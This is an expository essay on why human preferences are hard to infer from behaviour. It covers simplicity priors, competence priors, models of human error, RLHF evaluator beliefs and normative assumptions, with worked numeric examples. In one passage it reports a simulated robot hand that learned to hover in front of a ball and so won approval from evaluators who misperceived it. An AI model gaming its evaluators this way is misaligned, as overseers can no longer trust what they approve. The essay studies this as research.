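People can easily tell which of another person's actions reflect what that person wants and which are mistakes. Armstrong thinks this makes the task look easier than it is. The distinction is simple only with the help of theory of mind, a capacity for interpreting others that people can't switch off and that is very hard to write as code. Kokotajlo grants all this but asks again whether the resulting code is longer than the shortest program for the policy.

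Separating a person's preferences from their mistakes may not add much complexity, because a person's policy includes how they judge other people. Any program that generates the policy must therefore already make this separation somewhere, and pointing to that part might take few bits. But the judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. A pointer would have to specify whose judgement counts and in what circumstances, and several specifications of about the same length would give different answers.

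### Close competitors

Armstrong thinks the negated pair alone shows that simplicity fails. Kokotajlo replied that the parts of any theory can be negated so that the changes cancel, and that Ockham's razor would be useless everywhere if this mattered. Armstrong answered that the razor does work elsewhere, which shows that preferences are different. They might well be, because getting their sign wrong can leave someone worse off. If physicists swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" for electric charge throughout their theories, every prediction would stay the same and nobody would be harmed. But an app that gets the sign of Maya's rewards wrong sends her on the worst of the three walks.

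Under the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, the negated pair is longer than the sensible one, and even a small difference would help. Suppose these are the only two explanations, the negated pair is 3 bits longer, and each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. The sensible pair then has a probability of 8/9. An app that maximises expected reward behaves as if it were certain, because 8/9 of R plus 1/9 of −R is 7/9 of R. It has a 1/9 chance of losing 3 points, so its expected regret is a third of a point. But if the negated pair were 1 bit shorter, the same app would choose the worst walk. A change of description language can easily shift lengths by that much, so the hypothesis is incomplete until somebody specifies the language.

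Another commenter argued that if N explanations have similar complexity, the chance that the correct one is also the simplest is about 1/N, which is close to zero when N is large. Kokotajlo replied that theories of similar complexity need not be equally complex. Adding a pointless twist to a theory T produces a theory T* of similar length, but a search for the shortest theory won't settle on T*, because T is shorter.

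This answer works if the sensible explanation is T and fails if it is one of the modified versions. The commenter expects it to be a modified version, and would be astonished if people's behaviour were driven by a reward in their heads that they try to maximise. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) gives this doubt some support, noting that biological agents typically have no ground-truth reward function because rewards depend on the goals they are pursuing at any moment. If so, the shortest program for a person's behaviour describes some other mechanism, and the planner and reward function are an interpretation added on top.

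Kokotajlo has similar doubts. He expects better theories of the brain to describe many interacting components, leaving people to debate which ones an AI system should be faithful to and which it should improve on. He also suspects that program length alone is the wrong measure. A short program might reproduce someone's entire policy by simulating a simple universe until its inhabitants write the policy out, then copying it. He thinks a penalty for running time might help, but is unsure.

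### Favouring competent planners

A reader of one of Armstrong's summaries proposed adding a different assumption to simplicity. Each planner is scored by the average reward it earns when given reward functions drawn at random, with simpler ones more likely, and planners with higher scores receive a higher prior probability. The reader called this an evolutionary prior, because planners that usually achieve their goals are more likely to exist, and thought it would remove the no-free-lunch result. A forerunner is the measure of machine intelligence in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It sums an agent's expected performance over all computable environments, weighting each environment μ by 2^−K(μ), where K is Kolmogorov complexity.

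Maya's walk shows how the proposal works. A separate toss of a fair coin makes each of the four possible steps worth 1 or −1. Leaving simplicity aside for now, the average scores are as follows.

| Planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 |
| Greedy (ties broken at random) | 0.75 |
| Indifferent | 0 |
| Perfect, except for a craving that adds 5 to every pastry | 0 |
| Anti-greedy (ties broken at random) | −0.75 |
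| Negated perfect | −1 |

If R and −R are equally likely, a negated planner's score is the negative of the original's, because negating the rewards negates every value. The prior therefore breaks the near-tie in Proposition 8. If a planner's weight is exp(5 × score), the perfect planner receives about 22,000 times the weight of its negation.

Two other bad explanations have the top score. The perfect planner fits Maya's behaviour when combined with the greedy pair's reward function, which rewards whatever she does. It also fits her behaviour with a reward of zero everywhere, if it breaks ties in favour of her actual choices.

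Adding a penalty for length may not remove them. A planner that searches for the best policy is a short program, so the first of these explanations is only slightly longer than Maya's policy. The sensible pair can't be much shorter than the policy, so it is at most a few bits shorter than the first explanation. If the sensible pair includes any biases, its planner also scores lower on competence. A strong enough preference for competence would then select the explanation in which Maya never errs, even if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis were true.

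The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the craving. In this example, the prior counts heavily against a craving, whether or not Maya has one. In a fuller model, with thousands of decisions unrelated to pastries, a craving would barely lower her score, and the prior would provide almost no evidence either way.

So Theorem 1 still applies to the proposal, which supplies the missing prior over planners, P(p), by adding a normative assumption that people are competent. Evolution gives that assumption some support, since incompetent organisms tend to die out. But Armstrong and Mindermann object to a related idea, that many biases were sensible uses of limited brainpower in an ancestral environment, because it assumes that human goals are roughly evolution's goals. They think this is certainly false.

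### Kosoy's measure of agency

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has a more direct way to exclude contrived goals. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she scores a candidate utility function U, which assigns a value to a whole history instead of a single step. Leaving out the agent's beliefs about the world, the score is

score of U = length of the shortest program that does at least as well at U − length of U

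Suppose the goal of chess takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the shortest program that plays as well as a certain player takes 40,000. Winning then scores 39,000, the difference between the two, as an account of what the player wants. The contrived goal of acting exactly as this player does takes about as many bits to describe as the player's policy, so it scores about zero. Losing also scores badly, because very short programs can lose at least as often as this player.

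A commenter pointed out that, with unlimited time, a short program can pursue almost any goal by brute-force search, so even highly capable agents might score low. Kosoy agreed and treats this version as a toy model to be replaced by one that also counts computation.

A related version measures how rarely a randomly drawn policy would do as well at U. The result depends on how policies are drawn. Suppose Maya makes 1,000 two-way choices and a 200-bit program reproduces them all. If every sequence of choices is equally likely, a random policy matches hers with probability 2^−1000. The goal "do exactly this" then gains 1,000 bits of support against a complexity penalty of 200, and can beat any sensible goal. Kosoy makes simpler policies more likely, so Maya's has a probability of roughly 2^−200, and the gain and the penalty cancel.

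Under these measures, people have a goal to the extent that they are good at achieving it, so the measures also assume competence. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* goes further and describes an agent by the shortest utility program that makes its behaviour optimal, so any mistake counts as something the agent wants. Kosoy allows for mistakes and attributes them to limited resources or noise, arguing that people change their behaviour when they learn about them. This is true of many errors, but the Allais pattern stayed common even after people had read the argument against it.

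The measure also may not identify a unique goal. Kosoy conjectured that if a perfect agent is optimal for two computable utility functions, those functions must be equivalent near every possible history, apart from units and a constant. A commenter suggested altering the utility of outcomes far from anything the agent does, and Kosoy agreed that this disproves the conjecture as stated. Weaker versions may still hold.

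Kosoy expects the goal inferred from an imperfect agent to be inaccurate, possibly enough to cancel the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully than the agent does. *Finding Goals in the World Model* predicts, more optimistically, that a similar search would come ever closer to a person's utility function as the system's world model improves, even if the person is irrational in many ways. But a better world model doesn't make the person any more competent, so Kosoy's concern still applies.

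Kokotajlo gives an example in which simplicity and competence favor the same explanation, which could be wrong. Someone says they care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously to ineffective causes. Perhaps they do care and have several separate failings, or perhaps they want their peers to think they care. The second explanation is simpler and treats them as better at getting what they want. Kokotajlo is inclined to accept it, though he could imagine changing his mind. An assistant that accepted it would help the donor look generous, and if the donor really did care about the poor, this would make those failings worse.

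## The view that better models of human error will settle enough of it

A prior that favours competence treats mistakes as rare. Other researchers start from the mistakes, which psychologists and economists have studied for decades. People give in to immediate temptations, act on false beliefs and misjudge what they are looking at, and these mistakes often follow patterns. An observer who knew the pattern of Maya's mistakes could allow for it when inferring what she wants. The observer would still need an assumption about the planner, but these researchers hope psychology can supply one that is accurate enough for practical purposes.

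### Temptation and false beliefs

The restaurant study mentioned earlier is an early attempt to model human error. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) object to treating every lapse as random noise. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong.

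They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. The order reverses when both rewards are a month further away, because $100 after 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 after 31 days counts as $3.44. The person therefore plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the smaller one when day 30 arrives.

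A naive planner doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated planner does and plans around it. A third type doesn't discount at all. Each type may have accurate or false beliefs about the restaurants, which gives the six planners mentioned earlier. Their program evaluates many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, and gives more weight to those that make the observed path more probable.

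Alice, a simulated diner, heads for a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the same shop was closer to her starting point, so her path is inefficient whichever food she prefers. Naive planning explains this path. Suppose k is 1, the doughnut shop is three steps from the start and the café is two steps further on. If doughnuts are worth 10 to Alice and the café is worth C, she sets off for the café when C/6 exceeds 10/4, so C must be above 15. She gives in at the shop door when 10 exceeds C/3, so C must be below 30. Her lapse therefore shows that she prefers the café, though not overwhelmingly.

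The program could not rule out that Alice makes many random errors. A second diner, Beth, takes a long way round to the café. She may be avoiding the doughnut shop, she may be erring at random, or she may have wanted noodles without knowing that the noodle shop was closed. In a third example, a diner chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. A model without temptation gave the opposite result. But 0.59 is close to even odds, and it rises if random errors are given a lower prior probability, so the answer depends partly on the prior over planners.

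Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of Alice's and Beth's paths, after showing them earlier trips in which the diner went to the café. Participants gave their highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth was avoiding it. This is good evidence that the model matches how people explain one another's behavior. It can't confirm that the explanations are true, because the diners are fictional and have no preferences to check.

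### Learning the errors instead of listing them

A hand-written list of planners omits any error its writers did not think of. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested an alternative in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate the planner, whatever its biases were. Because of Theorem 1, the method also had to assume either that the reward function was already known in some tasks or that the person was close to optimal. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was a worse planner than an exact algorithm, and that loss outweighed the gain from learning.

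Systematic errors can even help an observer who understands them learn what a person prefers. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person could go after either of two rewards but might fall into a hole on the way. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behavior doesn't show which reward is larger. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the larger one. An observer who knows the person is optimistic learns the preference from this move, but would misread it if they assumed the person was rational.

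### What people compare when they compare two clips

Most systems trained on comparisons assume that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, where they describe two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip contains more reward because it leaves out the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

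They propose that people compare the regret of each stretch instead, meaning how much value the agent's decisions threw away. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret of a stretch = best value available at its start − (reward collected + best value available at its end)

The probability of preferring one stretch to another then follows the Boltzmann formula, with lower regret making a stretch more likely to be preferred. The two models give different predictions for the first leg of Maya's walk. The direct road has a reward of −1 and the bakery way −2, so the summed-reward model gives a 73% probability of preferring the direct road when β is 1. The best walk from the office is worth 1, and the bakery way still has a pastry worth 3 ahead. The regret of the direct road is therefore 1 − (−1 + 0) = 2, and that of the bakery way is 1 − (−2 + 3) = 0. The regret model gives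 an 88% probability of preferring the bakery way.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. After removing people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They scored each model by its average loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed reward model and 0.69 for coin-tossing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person made. The regret model did better, but it left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

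The difference mattered most when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the other model. With the largest training sets, both models led to near-optimal driving.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret reveal which policies are best, even if people never make random errors. Comparisons based on summed reward don't always. For example, subtracting 3 points from every leg of Maya's walk changes no comparison between single legs, because both sides lose the same amount. But the bakery route has two legs and the direct road has one, so their totals become −5 and −4, and the direct road now looks best.

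The regret model leaves a different gap, because reward shaping does not change the regret of any leg. In both columns of the earlier table of Maya's shaped rewards, the four legs have regrets of 2, 0, 0 and 3. Comparing single legs therefore reveals the shaping only if Maya judges them by summed reward, and people seem more inclined to judge by regret.

### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can also close the gap between people and the model by changing how people answer comparison questions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to do this without changing what people want, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Using the same kind of delivery game, they compared people who received some help or instruction with a control group who received none.

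| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's total or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Train people, then test them on the same game | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Train people, then test them on a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

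The first intervention is only a proof of concept, because displaying the figures requires knowing the reward function in advance. The others are practical. The training taught people to calculate a clip's total or its regret and gave them practice with feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The control group's answers were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

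For the last row, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or about better decision-making. In a further experiment, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could have a bad result. Neither new question significantly shifted people towards its intended model. One, designed to direct attention to where the vehicle ended up, significantly shifted them towards the regret model instead.

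The learned rewards usually improved when people conformed more closely to the preference model, with one exception. People trained to compare summed reward on a single game followed that model much more closely than the control group did, but the rewards learned from their answers performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what summed reward can identify. Training had made the model of these people more accurate, but their answers still did not contain enough information to determine the rewards.

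All these experiments also depend on telling people the reward function first. Someone who knows that a coin is worth 1 point can learn to add up coins. Maya has no list of point values, and if a craving distorts her sense of what a pastry is worth, teaching her to add correctly would preserve the distortion.

### What evaluators believe they are seeing

Some errors come from misperceiving the situation. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and human evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that treated their approval as accurate would learn that hovering is good. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting the approval as a response to what the evaluators believed had happened, which in this case was grasping.

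They assume that a person's valuation of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. The weights are what the system wants to learn. The feedback uses the same weights but applies them to the features the evaluator believes are present:

true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its weight)

feedback = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its weight)

One of their examples is computer code with four relevant features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose the evaluator gives these features weights of −10, −3, 1 and 2. She rates four samples and correctly sees all their features except a security flaw in sample D.

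| Sample | Believed features (flaw, syntax error, simplicity, validity) | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 0, 1 | −1 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 3 |
| C | 0, 3, 0, 2 | −5 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 1 (but it does contain a flaw) | 2 |

A system that detects the flaw in D and assumes she saw it too has four equations for four unknown weights. Samples A and C give −3 for syntax errors and 2 for validity. Since D is valid and flawed and scored 2, the weight of a flaw must be 0. The system's model of her is misspecified, but with no sign of trouble in its data, it infers that she doesn't mind security flaws.

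A system that knows she missed the flaw avoids this conclusion, but her feedback now fits any weight for flaws, including a large positive one. Her preferences are only partially identifiable even though the system's model of her is entirely correct, and having her rate more samples of the same kind would not help. A fifth sample that is valid and has a flaw she notices does help. She rates it −8, so the weight of a flaw is −8 − 2 = −10. The system can then score D at −8, correcting her rating of 2.

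Lang and Forré give the exact condition under which the ambiguity vanishes. Consider every change to the weights that would leave all the feedback the same. The true values of all possible outcomes are determined if and only if every such change also leaves those values the same. In their notation, E turns weights into feedback, Λ turns weights into true values, and V is the set of weights considered possible in advance, which must form a linear space. The ambiguity is then

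Λ(ker E ∩ V)

where ker E, the kernel of E, contains the changes that have no effect on feedback. The ambiguity vanishes when this set contains only zero. If the system rules out no weights in advance, the condition amounts to requiring that the actual features of every possible outcome can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the features the evaluator believed she saw. She may be wrong about many samples, provided that her beliefs cover enough combinations of features and the system knows what those beliefs were.

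That last requirement is demanding, because feedback alone doesn't show whether an evaluator missed the flaw or saw it and didn't care. Lang and Forré relax the requirement by allowing any model of her beliefs that is flexible enough to represent the true one, and they suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. They have not tested this. They also show that the flexible model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Still, false beliefs are a favourable case for this approach, because whether the code has a flaw is a matter of fact, and someone can ask the evaluator whether she noticed one.

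### People who are still learning

A viewer who is still discovering which films they like makes another kind of patterned error, which fades with experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can recover in this case under two alternative assumptions. One is that the viewer is a no-regret learner, whose average regret shrinks towards zero, and the other is that the viewer's behaviour approaches Boltzmann rationality.

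| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Learner approaching Boltzmann rationality |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Open, conjectured possible |
| The probabilities with which a Boltzmann chooser would take each action | Impossible in general | Open, conjectured possible |
| The size of the rewards | Impossible in general | Possible |

The answers are the same whether the learner faces the same choice repeatedly or moves between states, but in the second case the observer recovers each action's long-run value rather than its immediate reward.

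An observer can easily recover a no-regret learner's best action by predicting that whatever the learner did last time is best. For one repeated choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 point more than the learner's.

The impossibility results have an equally short proof. A viewer who picks a thriller every night from the start may like only thrillers or may like every genre equally. The choices are identical in both cases, and the regret is zero. In one of the cases, the observer's estimate must therefore be wrong by at least half the distance between the two reward functions, and the error recurs every night of observation.

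A viewer who approaches Boltzmann rationality keeps making errors, so the observer can work out how strong the viewer's preferences are from how often they pick each option, as with Maya's 88% of evenings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if the viewer learns fast enough. The guarantee holds only after the viewer has tried every option, and it is weaker when some options are rare. The conjectured results would avoid these conditions, which may be why they are still open even though their goals are less ambitious.

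Both assumptions exclude Maya's craving. If a pastry is worth −2 and she buys one every evening, she loses 3 points each time and never improves, so she is not a no-regret learner. Her choices also don't approach Boltzmann rationality under her true rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality is a poor account of limited human thinking, because a perfect Boltzmann chooser has to know the exact value of every action before erring at random.

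### How accurate the model has to be

Small errors in a model of human error can cause large errors in the learned rewards, so steady progress in psychology may not bring steady progress in value learning. Suppose a pastry is worth 11 points to Maya, which puts the bakery route 10 points ahead of the direct road, but on one evening in ten she is distracted and picks a route at random. She then takes the bakery route on 95% of evenings. For a 10-point lead, an app that assumes pure Boltzmann rationality with β at 1 would predict over 99.99%, which is off by only 5 percentage points. But to fit the 95%, the app infers a lead of only 2.9 points. When roadworks make the bakery route 5 points worse, the app sends her down the direct road, for a regret of 5 points.

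If the true lead were 100 points, her behaviour would be practically the same, and so would the app's estimate. Roadworks that took 50 points off that lead would then cause a regret of 50. The error in the estimated rewards can therefore be arbitrarily large even when the error in predicting behaviour is small and fixed.

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved more generally in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that small biases in behaviour, if chosen to do as much damage as possible, can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the human model. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate were more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They worked out exactly how far behaviour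 can depart from an assumed model before the inferred reward is off by more than a chosen amount, and concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

A more recent paper, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), concerns evaluators' beliefs about the AI system's abilities. In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An evaluator who expects flawless driving prefers the cliff road, but if the trained car is a mediocre driver, following that preference may send it over the edge.

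They compare the evaluator's beliefs with the ideal ones, meaning those that would lead to the best car that training on these comparisons could produce. Suppose she misjudges the long-run value of one action in one state by δ. Then

loss in the trained system's value ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 point can cost at most 10 points, and with γ at 0.99 at most 100. The limit is proportional to the error, which is encouraging, but the multiplier is large for systems that plan far ahead. The proof also assumes that the evaluator answers without random errors, compares single actions and is wrong in only one place. In a study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues found that simple prompts about an agent's abilities significantly changed people's preferences. This makes the problem real, but it also means that designers can do something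 about it.

### What a perfect model leaves open

Econometricians who work on dynamic discrete choice have studied the extreme case, in which the model of how people choose is exactly right. They infer preferences from sequences of decisions, often to predict the effects of a new policy. One study that Rawat and Rust describe used Danish car owners' behaviour under very high taxes on new cars to estimate their preferences. It then predicted that a lower car tax combined with a higher petrol tax would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. A description of past behaviour was not enough to make this prediction, because Denmark had little experience of lower car taxes.

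The usual model in this field is a form of Boltzmann rationality that looks ahead. The observer knows the formula and has unlimited data. Even so, choices reveal only differences between the long-run values of actions:

log(probability of a / probability of b) = value of a − value of b

where the values are in units that make β equal to 1. Three things determine these values: the rewards, the person's beliefs about what will happen, and how heavily they discount the future. With ten states and two actions in each, behaviour supplies 10 numbers, while by Rawat and Rust's count the rewards, beliefs and discount factor contain 211.

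Maya's turn at the office shows how the three get mixed up. Suppose an app records only which way she turns and calculates that the prospect of a pastry is worth 3 points to her at that moment. She may value a pastry at 3 and be sure of getting one. She may value it at 6 but believe the bakery is sold out half the time. Or she may value it at 6 and be sure of getting one, but discount pleasures at the end of a walk by half. If the bakery never sells out, telling her so would help only in the second case.

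Economists deal with this by fixing some of the unknowns. They often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and they often take the discount factor as given. Occasionally they can fix the rewards instead. In a study of professional tennis players, they assumed that a server wants only to win the game, which let them infer what servers believed about their chances with different serves. Most of life, however, has no agreed score like the one in tennis.

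Even with beliefs and discounting fixed, the rewards are not unique. Under a correct model of how a person chooses, one can always fit their behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that they take it. If Maya takes the bakery route on 88% of evenings, that route gets a reward of −0.13 and the direct road gets −2.1. This solution is the Boltzmann counterpart of the greedy pair, since it rewards her for doing whatever she tends to do.

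The standard remedy is to choose one action in each state, called an anchor, and assume its reward is known. A study of people reading serial fiction, for instance, assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero. The anchors determine all the other rewards, so if the anchors are wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the data just as well.

Suppose an analyst knows that the direct road is worth −1 to Maya, that the bakery route is worth 2 points more than the direct road, and that buying a pastry is worth 3 points more than walking past. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume Maya makes no errors at the bakery. The analyst wrongly assumes that walking past without buying is unpleasant and worth −2, when it is really worth 0. Buying must then be worth 1 instead of 3. To keep the bakery route 2 points better than the direct road, the walk to the bakery must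 be worth 0 instead of −2. Both sets of rewards explain everything Maya does today, but they have the same implications for only some changes.

| Change | Lead of the bakery route by the true rewards | Lead by the analyst's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Buying a pastry costs 1 point more | 1 | 1 |
| Buying a pastry costs 3 points more | −1 | −1 |
| A diversion takes the bakery route past her door without reaching the bakery | −1 | 1 |

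The price changes add a known amount to one reward and leave the streets unchanged, so the analyst's error cancels out. The diversion changes where an action leads, so the error matters, as it did with the shaped rewards. Rawat and Rust cite similar general results, which show that some important predictions hold across all the reward functions that fit, while others depend entirely on the anchor. An analyst can sometimes prove which kind a prediction is before relying on it.

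This example best supports the view that good models settle enough. An adviser doesn't need Maya's whole reward function if every candidate that fits leads to the same advice about the decision at hand. But all the candidates in the table come from a single planner that looks ahead and errs in a known way. Once the list includes planners with cravings of unknown strength, a pastry may be worth 3 or −2, and the candidates lead to different advice about whether she should buy one.

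Evans and colleagues faced the same choice when they described Alice's pull towards the doughnut shop as a flaw in her planning. They could instead have written it into her reward function, as a pleasure in eating doughnuts the moment she smells them, and predicted the same path. An observer can check a belief that a shop is open against its opening hours, but no similar fact about the street shows whether Alice's pleasure counts.

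## The view that value judgements have to be supplied

Someone has to decide whether Alice's pleasure in the smell of doughnuts counts as something she wants. People constantly make such decisions about each other and often agree, as they do about anchoring. Since Theorem 1 limits human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. The two hope that a system with a few of these assumptions built in could learn the rest from data.

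### Definitions, not evidence

Normative assumptions, such as "cravings do not count as wants" or "people plan flawlessly", let an observer choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour. In *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017), Armstrong argues that these assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, not a way of discovering it. An observer can use a clock to check Maya's claim that her walk took ten minutes. But if she sighs that the pastry was a mistake, nothing else she does could show whether the observer is right to believe her, because the rival explanation predicts the same sigh and the same purchases. Two programmers who make different assumptions about the sigh are using different definitions of what Maya wants, and more data about her behaviour could not resolve their disagreement.

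A commenter objected that this presupposes moral anti-realism, the view that there are no independent facts about what is valuable. A realist could also accept the theorem and treat the assumptions as guesses about such facts. Under either view, the system can't check its assumptions against behaviour.

Programmers can add a normative assumption by changing the system's prior probabilities or by adding an updating rule. Suppose an app gives a 25% probability to the explanation that Maya has a craving and a pastry is worth −2 to her, and 75% to the explanation that she has no craving and it is worth 3. Both explanations predict that she will buy a pastry and then sigh, so the sigh alone doesn't change these probabilities. The pastry has an expected value of 1.75, which makes the bakery walk worth −0.25. The direct road is worth −1, so the app sends her to the bakery.

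A programmer now adds a rule that expressed regret multiplies the odds of a craving by 4. This raises the odds from 1:3 to 4:3, a probability of 57%. The bakery walk is now worth about −1.86, so the app sends her straight home. Starting with a 57% prior would have had the same effect. Armstrong notes that the two methods are equivalent but that one may be much easier to compute. The advice here changes when the multiplier passes 2, and nothing in Maya's behaviour shows whether it should be higher or lower.

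### A sword or a phone

Armstrong's worked example is about someone who has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone as a gift. She says that she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Three quantities describe what she might want (Armstrong uses four constants, which combine into these):

- x is how much more she values the sword than the phone.
- s is how much more she values saying "happy" than "unhappy" after receiving the sword.
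- t is the same difference after receiving the phone.

The statements have no built-in meaning here, so she could enjoy making either one for any reason. Armstrong allows two planners, a rational one that always chooses the best option and an anti-rational one that always chooses the worst. If she is rational, her statements show that s is at least zero and t is at most zero. If she is anti-rational, they show that s is at most zero and t is at least zero. Her behaviour gives no evidence about x, because chance determines which gift she receives.

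| Planner | Gift she wants | What she wants to say | Compatible with "expressed regret is accurate"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Sword | The truth | Yes |
| Rational | Phone | The opposite of the truth | No |
| Anti-rational | Sword | The opposite of the truth, but she fails | Yes |
| Anti-rational | Phone | The truth, but she fails | No |

Assuming that expressed regret is accurate means that x is at least zero. This rules out both explanations in which she wants the phone, but not the one in which she is an anti-rational liar who wants the sword, tries to hide this, and blurts out the truth every time. The remaining ambiguity doesn't affect which present a system should choose for her next, since she wants the sword either way, but it does affect how a system should help her write a thank-you note, because the liar would want the note to be dishonest.

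The assumption also excludes the fourth explanation, which is the negation of the first, because negation reverses the sign of x. Simplicity could not exclude it, since the two explanations fit her behaviour equally well and are about equally simple.

Armstrong then lets her influence which gift she gets. If she tries to get the sword and says she is happy with it, the fully anti-rational planner no longer fits, because it would have made her avoid the sword. A planner that is competent at getting gifts and hopeless at lying still fits. But it is more complicated, so a preference for simplicity counts against it, especially after many variations of the experiment. In this example, simplicity is useful once a normative assumption has established which gift she wants.

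### When people don't mean what they say

Expressed regret isn't always accurate. The recipient of a gift may be speaking to a beloved but formal relative who has just given it to her, or she may be talking about a different gift. A commenter imagined someone who regrets every choice, whose regret would therefore carry no information about their preferences. Adding "it depends on the context" to the assumption that regret is accurate undoes much of the progress, because the system can explain away any awkward statement by supposing another exception. It then has to distinguish complicated biases from real values again.

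One remedy is to ask people about their own judgements, for example whether the regret they expressed on a certain occasion was genuine. If programmers assume that the answers are correct, the system can learn when to trust expressed regret. Armstrong also mentions looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. He warns that the assumption about people's answers needs others to balance it, since a system that relied on it alone might simply minimise regret, for example by ensuring that Maya never had to choose anything.

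*Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, which Armstrong wrote later in 2017, considers defining people's values by everything they say about them. People lie and mislead, so programmers might train the system on a database of statements labelled true or false. But the labels also come from people and can be just as biased as the statements. Armstrong thinks this definition would be of some use but would probably fail hideously in unusual cases.

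He then looks for the rules people use when they call something irrational. One rule is logical consistency, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. But people don't think it irrational to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason to switch. They call a change of behaviour irrational when its cause seems irrelevant. Judgements of rationality therefore depend heavily on a theory of which factors are irrelevant.

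Armstrong illustrates this with three versions of an anchoring experiment. The first uses a random number, as usual. In the second, the seller insults or compliments the buyers, and Armstrong bets that they would pay more after a compliment. In the third, the organisers also tell the buyers that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Although the behaviour has the same form each time, he regards the change in price as a bias in the first version, perfectly rational in the third, and somewhere in between in the second. He thinks the difference comes from the stories people tell about themselves, which treat pride and shame, but not random numbers, as real motives.

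A commenter extended the point to money pumps, sequences of trades that leave a person with inconsistent preferences steadily poorer. Economists use them as proof of irrationality, but somebody might enjoy the trades enough to pay for them. Ruling this out requires a theory of what kinds of things people care about.

Armstrong suggests first training a system to recognise the emotions and stories that people consider important, then letting it use those categories to learn from their answers. He admits this still amounts to people answering questions, and he did not test his hunch that it would be more stable. He later wrote that, in the best case, programmers could label a few examples of biases, beliefs and preferences, and the system would generalise from them. In the worst case, the categories are too tangled for this to work. Racial bias and hindsight bias, for instance, have little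 in common, and some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases.

### How a short assumption can identify a complicated reward

Even if Conjecture 9 is right and a sensible explanation of a person is very complex, the assumptions programmers supply need not be equally complex. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions need not be complex* gives an example in which the assumption is a rule that uses an agent's program as well as its observed behaviour.

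1. The rule searches the program for a component that takes a history (everything the agent has done and observed so far) and outputs a number.
2. It searches for a second component that takes the first component and a history, and outputs an action.
3. It checks that the program always chooses its actions by running the second component on the first.
4. If all this holds, it returns the first component as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it returns a reward of zero everywhere.

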